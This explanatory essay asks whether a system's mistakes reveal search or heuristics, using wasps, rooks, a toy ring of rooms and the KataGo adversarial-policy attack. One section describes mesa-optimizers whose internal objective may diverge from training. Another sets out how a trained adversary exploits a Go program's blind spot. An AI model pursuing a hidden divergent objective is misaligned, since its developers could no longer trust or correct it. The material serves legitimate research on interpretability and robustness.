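# Why a system's errors do not show whether it searches or applies heuristics

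## Inferring mechanism from mistakes

Researchers often use a system's mistakes to infer how it makes decisions, whether the system is a chess program, a robot, a language model, an insect or a person. They usually consider two explanations. A system that uses *search* generates several possible actions or sequences of actions at the time of the decision, predicts and scores their outcomes, and takes the best. A *heuristic* is a learned or built-in rule that maps features of a situation to a response without comparing predicted outcomes. Complex systems seldom rely on one such rule, so the serious alternative to search is a *library of heuristics*, a large set of rules whose combined outputs determine the response.

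Researchers commonly expect systems that search to make different mistakes from systems that apply heuristics, and inferring mechanism from mistakes relies on that expectation. The expectation has some merit, but mistakes also depend on what a system has learned, so the inference is weaker than it looks.

### Two drivers and a closed bridge

Two drivers set out for a station across the river. The first searches: before each trip she traces several routes on a map, estimates how long each would take and picks the quickest. The map is her *world model*, which a system uses to predict the results of actions. Scoring the predicted trips is a separate job called *evaluation*, and she could underrate the ring road even if her map were perfect. The second driver never opens a map. After thirty years in the town, he has a library of heuristics, which are his habits for nearly every junction (left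 at the church, straight on at the school).

The council closed the old bridge last month. The first driver's map is two years old, and the second driver has not crossed the river since spring, so both drive to the bridge and have to turn back. Each has made a *confident failure*, a wrong choice to which the chooser assigns a high probability of success, and the two failures look the same to someone watching from the pavement.

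It would help somewhat to watch for longer and collect each driver's *error profile*, which covers where the mistakes occur, how they grow with difficulty or novelty, and how confident the driver is when making them. The first driver should do better in a district that her map covers but the second driver's habits do not. In a district newer than the map, she may do worse than him if his habits include following the signs for the centre. His performance might even show *graceful degradation*, declining gradually as the streets become less familiar. The observer still faces *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence at hand fits two or more rival explanations.

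Other evidence can distinguish the two drivers. If both learn that the bridge is closed, the first driver crosses it off the map, and every route that used it changes at once, including routes she has never driven. The second may have to relearn his trips one by one. Psychologists call this test *transition revaluation*. They change one fact about what leads to what and observe which choices change without retraining. The observer could also measure *latency*, the time or number of computing steps a system takes to respond. The first driver should need longer before setting off when she has more routes to compare, although response times have their own ambiguities.

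Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal activity. They can train a *probe*, a small model that reads a given piece of information from that activity. To test whether part of the activity affects the output, they can remove it (*ablation*) or replace it with activity from another input (*activation patching*). These methods can reveal *look-ahead*, in which the network uses representations of later moves or states to compute its present choice. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it does not require comparing alternatives.

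### The wasp that repeats herself

A famous attempt to infer a mechanism from a mistake concerns *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. In the engineer D. E. Wooldridge's 1963 account, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge reported forty repetitions, all with the same result, and likened the behaviour to subroutines in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that passes for intelligence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett returned to the story over some thirty years. On this reading, a single error showed that the wasp's apparent forethought was a fixed routine.

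Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the results had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the test in 1879, repeated it forty times on one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Wooldridge passed on only the forty repetitions. His likely source, a popular book from 1931, also reported the opposite result in the same paragraph. George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested an American *Sphex*, and she stopped making the extra visit after her prey had been moved a few times.

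In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten broke the loop. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Keijzer mainly criticizes how the story was retold. Cognitive scientists kept the striking story and left out the counter-evidence, in one case after learning of it. His material also bears on the inference from mistakes to mechanism, because repeating the visit may benefit the wasps that do it. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to pull the prey in. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, since prey can lodge in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. A wasp that compared outcomes and expected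 trouble from skipping the visit would therefore also go back down every time.

Breaking the loop is not evidence of search either. Gerard Baerends observed wasps that repeated the visit up to twenty times before they stopped making it. He explained both the repetition and its end by an internal state that allows a small set of actions. This explanation does not require the wasp to compare outcomes. None of these studies shows that wasps search, but the number of repetitions could not have settled whether they do.

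### The case for reading errors

There is nonetheless a good argument that errors are better evidence than successes. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) describe a many-to-one mapping problem, in which several different cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour. A "success test", which asks only whether an animal or a machine solves a problem, therefore provides little evidence of how it did so. They recommend "signature testing", the search for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns in how a system processes information. This is appealing because methods that reach the same correct answer may still make different mistakes.

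*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* discusses an example in rooks. In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a transparent tube with food inside and two traps, one that worked and one harmless decoy. Seven birds learned to get the food out, and all seven then solved a second tube with a different decoy. Judged by success alone, they seemed to understand traps. But the working trap in both tubes had a black disc at the bottom, and a bird could have learned to keep the food away from the disc. The researchers therefore built two more tubes without that trap, designed so that a bird could not solve both by following a single visual cue. Only one of the seven birds, Guillem, solved both.

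The researchers learned more from the six failures than from the seven earlier successes. The failures favour the black-disc rule for those six birds, but they don't settle the question. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* describes a rich form of associative learning in which an animal uses experience to build a predictive model of its surroundings. A rook that learned this way could solve all four tubes without a separate faculty of causal reasoning. On this account, the failures are harder to explain than the successes, since rooks have handled solid objects all their lives. Perhaps the apparatus was too unlike anything in a rook's normal life.

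The same paper endorses signature testing on the ground that organisms with the same mechanism should show similar patterns of error. Even if this is true, it does not follow that similar patterns come from the same mechanism, which is what an investigator who starts from the patterns needs to assume.

Errors can be very informative about what a person has learned. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) classified people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The largest category, "attribute misselection", accounted for 45.2% of the errors, and another kind came from people who had correctly applied part of the right rule. Overall, the mistakes were partial or simplified versions of the right rule, not random departures from it. An error of this kind shows fairly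 well what rule the person had in mind, but it doesn't show how they arrived at it, because they could have reached the same partial rule by comparing several candidates or by taking the first that came to mind.

*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the case for using errors as evidence to comparisons between people and AI systems. It argues that equal accuracy can wrongly suggest similar processing or knowledge, and that coarse error statistics can hide the details that distinguish strategies. It proposes a typology of errors for any kind of agent, but cautions that comparing errors alone "could give a partial picture" and recommends looking at an agent's behaviour more broadly. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, goes further and doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one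 problem. The same error, like the same success, can come from many different processes.

### The usual rule, and the assumption it leaves out

A common diagnostic assumes that systems using rules fail abruptly outside the rules' coverage, while systems that search fail gradually as problems get deeper. Rules are expected to fail abruptly because each one applies only when a situation has the features that trigger it, and where no rule applies, the system has nothing to fall back on.

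A system that searches can also become less accurate as problems get deeper. With 30 options at every step, there are 900 two-step sequences and 810,000 four-step sequences, so a system with a fixed amount of computing covers a smaller share of them as depth increases. Prediction errors also accumulate, which lowers accuracy gradually rather than suddenly. If a world model gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets a whole five-step sequence right about 77% of the time, a ten-step sequence 60% and a twenty-step sequence 36%.

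Predicting a system's errors requires assumptions about both how it computes and what it has learned. Let *M* be the mechanism, *K* what the system has learned (a world model and an evaluation if it searches, a stock of rules if it does not) and *E* the error profile. The mechanism alone determines only an average prediction over the things the system might have learned: P(*E* | *M*) = Σ P(*E* | *M*, *K*) · P(*K* | *M*), where the sum runs over *K*. A planner whose world model is exact in one region and wrong in the next will fail abruptly at the border, with full confidence. A library of many overlapping rules may lose accuracy gradually, as fewer of them apply. If a planner with one body of knowledge and a rule library with another make the same errors, those errors favour one mechanism only to the extent that the investigator has independent reason to think its body of knowledge is more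 likely. Such a pair can be constructed exactly in a made-up world of twelve rooms in a ring.

People often make this allowance for one another. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* says that human errors tend to come at the edges of someone's knowledge, which is a claim about *K*.

Some researchers use methods that allow for similar errors having different causes. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer from an actor's behaviour whether an error comes from a "blind spot", something missing from the actor's representation of the situation, or from another source, such as noise in execution or a systematic fault in the actor's policy. They can attempt this because their statistical model specifies beforehand how each source produces errors. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement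 system for AI agents, labels errors in failed attempts at reasoning problems but warns that the labels are "not root-cause attributions" and that a wrong final answer is not enough to infer a particular fault in the process. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats its own error categories as a source of hypotheses, which seems about the right way to use them.

### Why the mechanism matters for AI

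The distinction matters in AI safety because one influential account of the risks concerns internal search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. When training produces a neural network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*. They worry that its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. They say explicitly that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior".

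In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. The agent walks to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a case of a system pursuing the wrong objective, but both a planner that scores its plans by whether they end at something red and a network with learned rules for steering towards red would behave this way. The difference matters beyond this example because, on their account, a system that searches can produce behaviour quite unlike anything in its training. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that ultimately worry them.

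Knowing how developers trained a network also does not show whether it searches or applies heuristics. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to find the next step along a path through a graph. They could learn to search, but only from training data on which shortcuts and heuristics did not work.

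Researchers still try to infer the causes of AI systems' errors from the errors themselves. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers split AI models' errors into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which scatters from one attempt to the next. They wanted to know whether failures look like the systematic pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess". Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* objects that a model can also be wrong in a consistent direction because its frame of reference no longer matches reality. Like a driver with an outdated map, such a model may have a perfectly good goal.

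The distinction between search and heuristics also does not depend on what a system is made of. Carlini (2025), in *A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions*, wrote a chess program as a long list of simple rules, each of which finds and replaces a pattern in a string of characters. When run in order, the rules carry out a search. They copy the string once for each move the computer could make, generate the opponent's replies, score the resulting positions, and keep the move that leaves the computer best off after the opponent's strongest reply. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* allows that a neural network may likewise consist of simple learned functions and still use them to search or plan.

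One flaw Carlini mentions in his engine is that it includes illegal moves when it works out the opponent's replies. These moves would leave the opponent's own king in check, but excluding them would take another level of search. The engine therefore sometimes passes over a good move because of an illegal reply. Someone who had only the record of the game might attribute the weak move to a gap in a list of rules. The code shows that the engine searched and compared its options as it was written to do, but included illegal replies in its predictions.

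## A ring of twelve rooms: two mechanisms with the same errors

Twelve rooms, numbered 0 to 11, form a ring, with a door between each room and the next. The door between room 11 and room 0 is shut, and the other eleven are open. An agent starts in room *s*, receives a goal room *g*, and has to choose whether to go up, towards higher numbers, or down, towards lower ones. Because of the shut door, the right choice is always up if *g* is higher than *s* and down if it is lower. There are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of start and goal, few enough for an investigator to test them all and list every mistake. Let *d* be the difference between the two room numbers, which is also the number of steps the trip takes.

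### A planner with an old map

The planner's map dates from before someone shut the door. For each trip, the planner follows the map to the goal in both directions and takes the shorter way. The open way takes *d* steps, and the way through the shut door would take 12 − *d*. The planner therefore wrongly chooses the way through the shut door whenever *d* is more than 6. At *d* = 6 the two ways tie, and the planner takes the one that happens to be open.

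A trip from room 9 to room 1 shows the mistake. On the map, the trip takes four steps up, through 10, 11 and 0, or eight steps down, so the planner goes up and meets the shut door. There are 2(12 − *d*) ordered pairs of rooms at each distance *d*, which gives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 pairs for distances 7 to 11. The planner errs on all 30 of these pairs, or 22.7% of the 132, and on none of the others.

On each of these 30 pairs, the wrong way looks shorter by *d* − (12 − *d*) = 2*d* − 12 steps, which is 2 steps at *d* = 7 and 10 steps at *d* = 11. If the planner's confidence grows with this difference, it is most confident in its mistake on the trip from room 11 to room 0, which the map shows as adjacent rooms. It is equally confident on the trip from room 5 to room 6, which it gets right.

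### A library that blurs the rooms

The rule library groups neighbouring rooms into blocks of equal size. Instead of a map, it has one rule for each ordered pair of different blocks, such as "from the first block to the third, go up". When the start and the goal are in the same block, no rule applies and the library picks a direction at random.

All its rules are correct, so it can go wrong only inside a block. Six blocks of two rooms contain 12 ordered pairs that share a block, and random choice gets half of those wrong on average. Larger blocks contain more such pairs:

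| Blocks | Rules | Pairs that share a block | Expected errors | Share of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 22.7% |

Suppose the number of blocks reflects how familiar the ring is, with six for a library built from long experience and two for one built from very little. Performance then declines gradually as familiarity falls, and even two rules are enough for 77% of the pairs. Every error occurs at even odds, so none is made with high confidence.

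With two blocks, the library and the planner have the same expected number of errors but no errors in common. The library errs only on rooms in the same block, which are at most five apart, and the planner errs only on rooms at least seven apart. An investigator who compared only their accuracy would find no difference. Their full error profiles differ sharply, but the investigator would be wrong to attribute that difference to the mechanism.

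### The same profiles, the other way round

The rule library could instead hold a table of 132 entries, one for each pair, recorded while the door was still open. Each entry gives a direction and the number of steps that direction saved then. The agent looks up the pair and goes in the listed direction, without comparing routes. If ties in the table were settled as the planner settles them, the agent makes the same 30 errors as the planner, on the same pairs. Its confidence also matches the planner's, because the stored savings are the same advantages that the planner calculates from its map.

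The planner's performance can also decline gradually. If it draws a map at random before each trip, showing the door open with probability *q* and shut otherwise, the expected number of errors is 30*q*. As its information about the door gets less reliable and *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the expected errors rise from 6 to 12, 18 and 30, the same figures as in the table above. But these errors still fall on distant pairs, and on each trip the planner treats the map it has drawn as correct.

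A different map removes those last differences. Suppose the planner's map shows the blocks in the right order and the shut door, but not the order of the rooms within each block. For a trip between blocks, the planner compares the two directions and finds that only one leads to the goal. For a trip within a block, the two directions tie, so it picks one at random. The planner searches on every trip, yet it makes the same errors as the block library, with the same probabilities.

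| | Detailed knowledge, out of date | Current knowledge, uncertain or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | Map with the door open: 30 confident errors, all on pairs more than 6 apart | Door open with probability *q*: 30*q* expected errors. Map of blocks: 6, 12, 18 or 30 expected errors, at even odds |
| **Rule library** | Full table recorded with the door open: the same 30 confident errors | Rules for blocks: 6, 12, 18 or 30 expected errors, at even odds |

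In this world, moving across a row changes the errors a great deal, while moving down a column can leave them unchanged. The ring is artificial, but real Go programs and robot planners also search with wrong predictions or evaluations.

### What the errors are still worth

The errors still rule out some combinations of a mechanism and a body of knowledge. The 30 confident errors rule out a planner with a correct map, which would make no errors, and the block library, which never fails on those pairs.

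The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point about theories in physics early in the twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was an unknown planet, which led them to discover Neptune. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. Saying "the agent is a planner, but its map is old" also keeps a hypothesis by changing an assumption, and it can likewise be right or wrong.

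The encyclopedia calls this *holist* underdetermination and distinguishes it from *contrastive* underdetermination, where rival explanations fit the same evidence, as with the two drivers. The ring example involves both, since a failed prediction may result from an error in the assumed map, and the planner and the full table fit the same 30 errors. The encyclopedia also separates evidence that is insufficient for now from evidence that could never be sufficient. The evidence on the planner and the table is only insufficient for now, because further tests can distinguish them.

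Bayes' rule shows how far the errors alone should move an investigator. Let *E* be the 30 confident errors. Then

P(search | *E*) = P(*E* | search) · P(search) / [P(*E* | search) · P(search) + P(*E* | library) · P(library)].

Suppose the investigator starts at even odds and thinks that a planner in this ring has a 0.3 chance of holding the old map and otherwise holds a correct one. A planner produces *E* only with the old map, so P(*E* | search) is 0.3. If the investigator also gives a rule library a 0.3 chance of being the old full table, and no other library would produce *E*, the probability of search stays at 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. If the old table has only a 0.1 chance, the probability of search rises to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. If instead the old map has a 0.1 chance and the old table a 0.3 chance, it falls to 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

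The three calculations differ only in the investigator's opinion of what each system is likely to know, and that opinion can be well founded. A map of a ring with *n* rooms records *n* doors, while a full table needs *n*(*n* − 1) entries. For 12 rooms, that is 12 doors against 132 entries, but for 1,000 rooms it is 1,000 against 999,000. In a large world, an investigator may reasonably doubt that any system had the experience or storage to fill the table. This is probably the best reason for reading planner-like errors as a sign of planning, but it is weaker where the world is regular. One rule reproduces the whole table for the twelve rooms: go away from the goal's number if it differs from the current room's number by more than six, and towards it otherwise. Whenever a short rule can replace the table, counting the table's entries overstates what a rule library needs.

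### Correcting one door

The old-map planner and the old table respond differently when the investigator corrects their shared mistake about a door. Once the planner marks the door as shut, its answers change for 30 pairs at once, including trips it has never made, and the other 102 answers stay the same. The table has no entry for the door, so correcting it means rewriting each of its 30 wrong entries.

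This is the simplest form of transition revaluation, the test that distinguished the two drivers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, call a system *model-based* if it computes its choices from a model of what leads to what, and *model-free* if it relies on values or choices stored from experience. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same asymmetry between the two kinds of system in general, and explains it as a trade-off in which storing answers saves computation but reduces flexibility.

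How the agent learns that the door is shut affects the test. If it finds out by trying the door from room 11, an agent that uses a table could correct its entries for trips starting there, which are five of the 30 wrong entries. The informative tests therefore start in other rooms. For example, the investigator can put the agent in room 9, ask it to go to room 1, and record its first choice before it walks the route again. A planner will now go down, while the table entry is still "up".

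Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a similar test, based on the detour experiments that the psychologist Edward Tolman ran with rats. They let an agent learn the shortest path through a maze, placed a barrier on that path, and gave the agent experience only at the barrier. When returned to the start, a model-based agent takes the detour on its first attempt, whereas a model-free agent generally has to travel from the start to the barrier before its choice at the start changes. Russek and colleagues stress that they predict a difference in kind, not in learning speed. In their simulations, an algorithm that failed such a test failed it at every parameter setting.

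It matters that the investigator changes a door instead of using *reward revaluation*, in which the links stay the same and the payoff at the end changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took both tests as measures of model-based learning. But an agent can pass the reward test with a halfway form of storage called the *successor representation*. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. To value a state, the agent multiplies those expected visits by the current rewards and adds them up. The new values are therefore right as soon as a reward moves, but when a door shuts, the stored visits still include routes through it.

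*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared the two tests in people. In the first of two experiments, 58 participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards. In some games the researchers had swapped the final rewards, and in others the links between the second and third pictures. Either change reversed which first picture led to more money, and participants had to say which one they now preferred without having seen the first pictures again.

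People adjusted after both changes, but more after swapped rewards than after swapped links, and they took longer to answer when the links had changed. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both changes, a pure table should adjust to neither, and a pure successor representation should fail completely on the links. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with model-based computation. In the second experiment, they checked whether links are simply harder to learn than rewards by adding a condition in which a new reward changed the best choice at a middle step, and therefore the state that people should expect to reach from the start. Participants had only a reward to learn, yet they performed much as they did in the changed-links condition.

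Real subjects may therefore give answers between those the ring allows. An agent that fails the test may also be a planner that never registered the news about the door, so the investigator should check that the agent has stopped trying the door in room 11 before asking about rooms 9 and 1.

### Counting the rooms it examines

We can test which mechanism a system uses by measuring its latency, without changing the door. Suppose the planner searches outwards on its map, checking one room further in each direction until it reaches the goal. It makes two checks if the goal is one step away on the map, four if it is two steps away, and twelve if it is six steps away. The table needs one look-up for any pair of rooms, whatever the distance.

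The planner's response time depends on the distance on its map. With the old map, it makes two checks before giving the wrong answer for the trip from room 11 to room 0, although the real trip is the longest in the ring. Once it has marked the door as shut, the same question takes eleven checks, all of them downwards. If the planner became slower on that question after the correction while the table's response time stayed the same, an investigator would have quite specific evidence that the planner was using a map.

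A flat response time would be weaker evidence, because a planner that traced both routes to the end before comparing them would cover *d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 steps for every pair on the old map. A rising time does not always mean search either, since an agent that reads through a stored list can also take longer as the list grows.

### How caching blurs both tests

Both tests assume that the planner plans from scratch each time and that the table changes only through new trips. Systems that cache (store the results of earlier computation for reuse) can violate either assumption.

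*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* suggests letting a planner store its solutions to problems it meets repeatedly, such as the way from one's bed to the bedroom door. If the planner in the ring stores a solution for every pair of rooms, it ends up with the full table. Its response times are then the same for every pair, and after the correction it may repeat the 30 old errors until it discards the stored answers. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes the general problem with such reuse as "slips of action when cached values are out-of-date". This agent searches on pairs that are new to it and looks up the rest. The investigator can allow for this by not asking about some pairs until after the correction.

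An agent can also fix its table between the correction and the test. In Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, an agent learns from real steps and, between them, from steps it replays from memory or generates from a learned model. In the ring, such an agent could learn in room 11 that the door is shut, replay the step from 10 to 11 and lower the stored value of going up from 10, then do the same for 9, and so on. Russek and colleagues note that, with enough replay, the agent's stored values can match those of a planner. The agent would then pass the transition test while still answering each question with one look-up.

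There is some evidence that people do this. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned the brains of 24 people during a two-step task. The researchers changed the rewards at the second step and gave participants three 30-second rests while they learned the new ones. During the rests, the researchers looked for brain activity typical of the kind of picture shown at the first step, which participants had not seen since the change. People with more of this activity later changed their first-step choices more (a rank correlation of 0.54), and no such relation appeared in blocks without a relevant change. The sample is small, the finding is a correlation, and the researchers changed rewards, not links. Still, it suggests that people can do some of their planning before they are asked the question, and response times would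 not include that planning.

Varying the pause would help separate these cases. Replay takes time, and Russek and colleagues point out that a Dyna agent without enough time to replay performs like an ordinary model-free agent. If such an agent is asked about rooms 9 and 1 immediately after learning that the door is shut, it should still go up. It should go down only after a rest, and then as quickly as ever. A planner without stored answers should go down without needing a rest, after checking two rooms above it and eight below.

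## KataGo's circular groups: a searching program that fails with confidence

The old-map planner and the old table made the same mistakes because they shared the same wrong information. Researchers can run that comparison on a real system, KataGo, a program for the board game Go, by switching off its search while keeping everything it has learned. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it was still the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to beat it.

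In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the group and removes it from the board. A player who loses a large group often loses the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

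Given a position, KataGo's neural network produces two main outputs: a *policy*, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learned both by playing against itself. With the search off, it chooses moves directly from the policy. The program's design makes this a heuristic.

With the search on, KataGo uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition is a *visit*. The program starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. On its own turns it takes the move with the highest

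*Q* + α · *P* · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after that move, and *P* is the policy's probability for the move. *N* is the number of positions in the tree from the current point on, *n* is the number that follow the move, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far. The second is larger for moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts the second term and takes the move with the lowest total, because the opponent is trying to beat KataGo. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position and the network estimates its value. Once the visits run out, the program favours the move that received the most.

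KataGo searches in the full sense. The rules of Go are part of the program, so it predicts what each move does to the board without error. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result. Otherwise, it relies on the network's estimate, which can be wrong.

### An opponent that beginners can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. Its search used the network this way to predict KataGo's replies.

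The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo passed when the current score favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. They trained another adversary against the defended version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness.

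In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a square of four stones that any good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with a group that formed a closed loop. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary surrounded the loop. KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, and the team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

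The adversary itself plays badly. A novice on the team beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 games. Its results against KataGo were very different:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
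| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays better than any human at about 128 visits. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the group. The team's expert learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, so the weakness does not depend on one lucky sequence of moves.

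### The same blunder with the search on and off

Someone who had only the game records would probably conclude that KataGo was applying rules. It plays superbly in familiar positions but fails abruptly and with full confidence in a rare one, which the usual diagnostic takes as a sign that a system has met a case its rules don't cover. The conclusion would be roughly right for the version without search but wrong for the version that searches with 4,096 visits, even though both lose in the same way.

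A single loss is weak evidence of whether KataGo was searching. Suppose an observer knows that the defended KataGo is playing either without search or with 4,096 visits, and considers the two equally likely. The probability of a loss is about 1 without search and 0.957 with it. By Bayes' rule, one loss lowers the probability that the program was searching from 50% to 0.957 / 1.957, or 48.9%. If the searching option were instead the original version with ten million visits, the probability would fall to 42%.

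A win would be far more informative, because the version without search won none of its 1,048 games. The rare success would therefore reveal the search, although errors are supposed to be better evidence of mechanism than successes. A long run of results would also help, but only because Wang and colleagues had already measured how often each version loses.

The game record shows KataGo just as confident when it makes the early-passing blunder, but a little search mostly removes the error. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, although it won only 1.2% of them. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% to 8% when KataGo searched with 16 visits instead of 8. This is probably because the loss is only two passes away. A short search reaches the end of the game, where the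 program uses the real result. Both blunders come from the same network, and whether search corrects them depends on how far ahead the program must look to find the mistake.

### Why more search helps only partly

Search could correct the mistake about circular groups by following the right line of play to the capture, because the network usually judges who is ahead accurately once the stones are off the board. But the network also guides the search, and it rates the group as safe in nearly every position before the capture, so it evaluates both the move that saves the group and the move that loses it as winning.

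Under the formula, if several moves have the same *Q*, the program divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to *P*. A saving move to which the policy gives a probability of 0.1% therefore receives only three or four of 4,096 visits. The line of play that ends in capture gets even fewer, because the program must choose an unpromising move several times in a row. If, for illustration, each move in the line gets a tenth of the visits that reached the position before it, a line of six moves gets one visit in a million, and a line of eight gets one in a hundred million. When a visit does reach the capture, the program averages its low value with all the values that were too high. It needs to return several times before *Q* falls noticeably and draws more visits to the danger.

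Wang and colleagues found that the adversary had learned to set longer traps. In games that KataGo lost using 1,600 visits per move, an average of 6.4 moves separated its last chance to win from the fastest possible capture. When KataGo used ten million visits and lost to the fully trained adversary, the average was 8.4. The difference was statistically significant in a sample of 25 games of each kind.

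The falling win rates in the table do not by themselves prove that search corrects KataGo's judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse the more KataGo searches. KataGo might also form fewer loops when it searches more, without judging them any better. The difference between 82% and 72% is only five games out of 50, which could easily be chance.

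To avoid some of these problems, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had just missed its last chance to win, and increased the search on each. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but at 500,000 it preferred a winning move in eight. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

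So search does help, and with unlimited search KataGo would make no mistakes. Raising the budget from 1,600 visits to 500,000 would change KataGo's choice in most of the first ten positions, but raising it from a million to a billion would bring no improvement in the other five. KataGo is searching in both cases, so a mistake that persists with more search is weak evidence that a system isn't searching.

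### Looking for the mistake inside the network

Wang and colleagues also examined the network with the search off. They built pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the loop was complete in one and broken in the other. The difference barely affected the score and did not change the best next moves or the safety of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

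The researchers compared the network's activity on the two positions, layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version trained on circular groups. They did not stand out in a control pair where the loop was already broken and the changed stone made no difference to it.

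This evidence is much more specific than anything in the game records because it links the misjudgement to the loop itself and to a place in the network. But it is still only a correlation. Differences between the older and later versions begin to grow around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect a mistake made earlier. Ablating or patching those channels, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a target for intervention, would be a stronger test.

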